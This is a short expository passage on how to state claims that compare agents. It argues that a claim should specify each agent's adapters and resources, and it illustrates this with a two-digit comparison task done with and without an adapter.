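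A comparison between two agents can be useful even if they have different adapters or resources. Someone choosing between a person and a robot may want each to work in the way that suits it best, while a psychologist may want both to work under the same limits. If the claim states which adapter and resources each agent had, both readers can tell whether it answers their question.

For example, "this agent can tell whether two digits differ" is too vague to check when the agent registers only the second digit. A full claim would include the agent's accuracy with and without an adapter. The agent is right in all four states when an adapter has already compared the digits and written the result in the second place, but in only half of them when it receives the digits unchanged. Given both results, readers could decide whether to credit the agent or the adapter.
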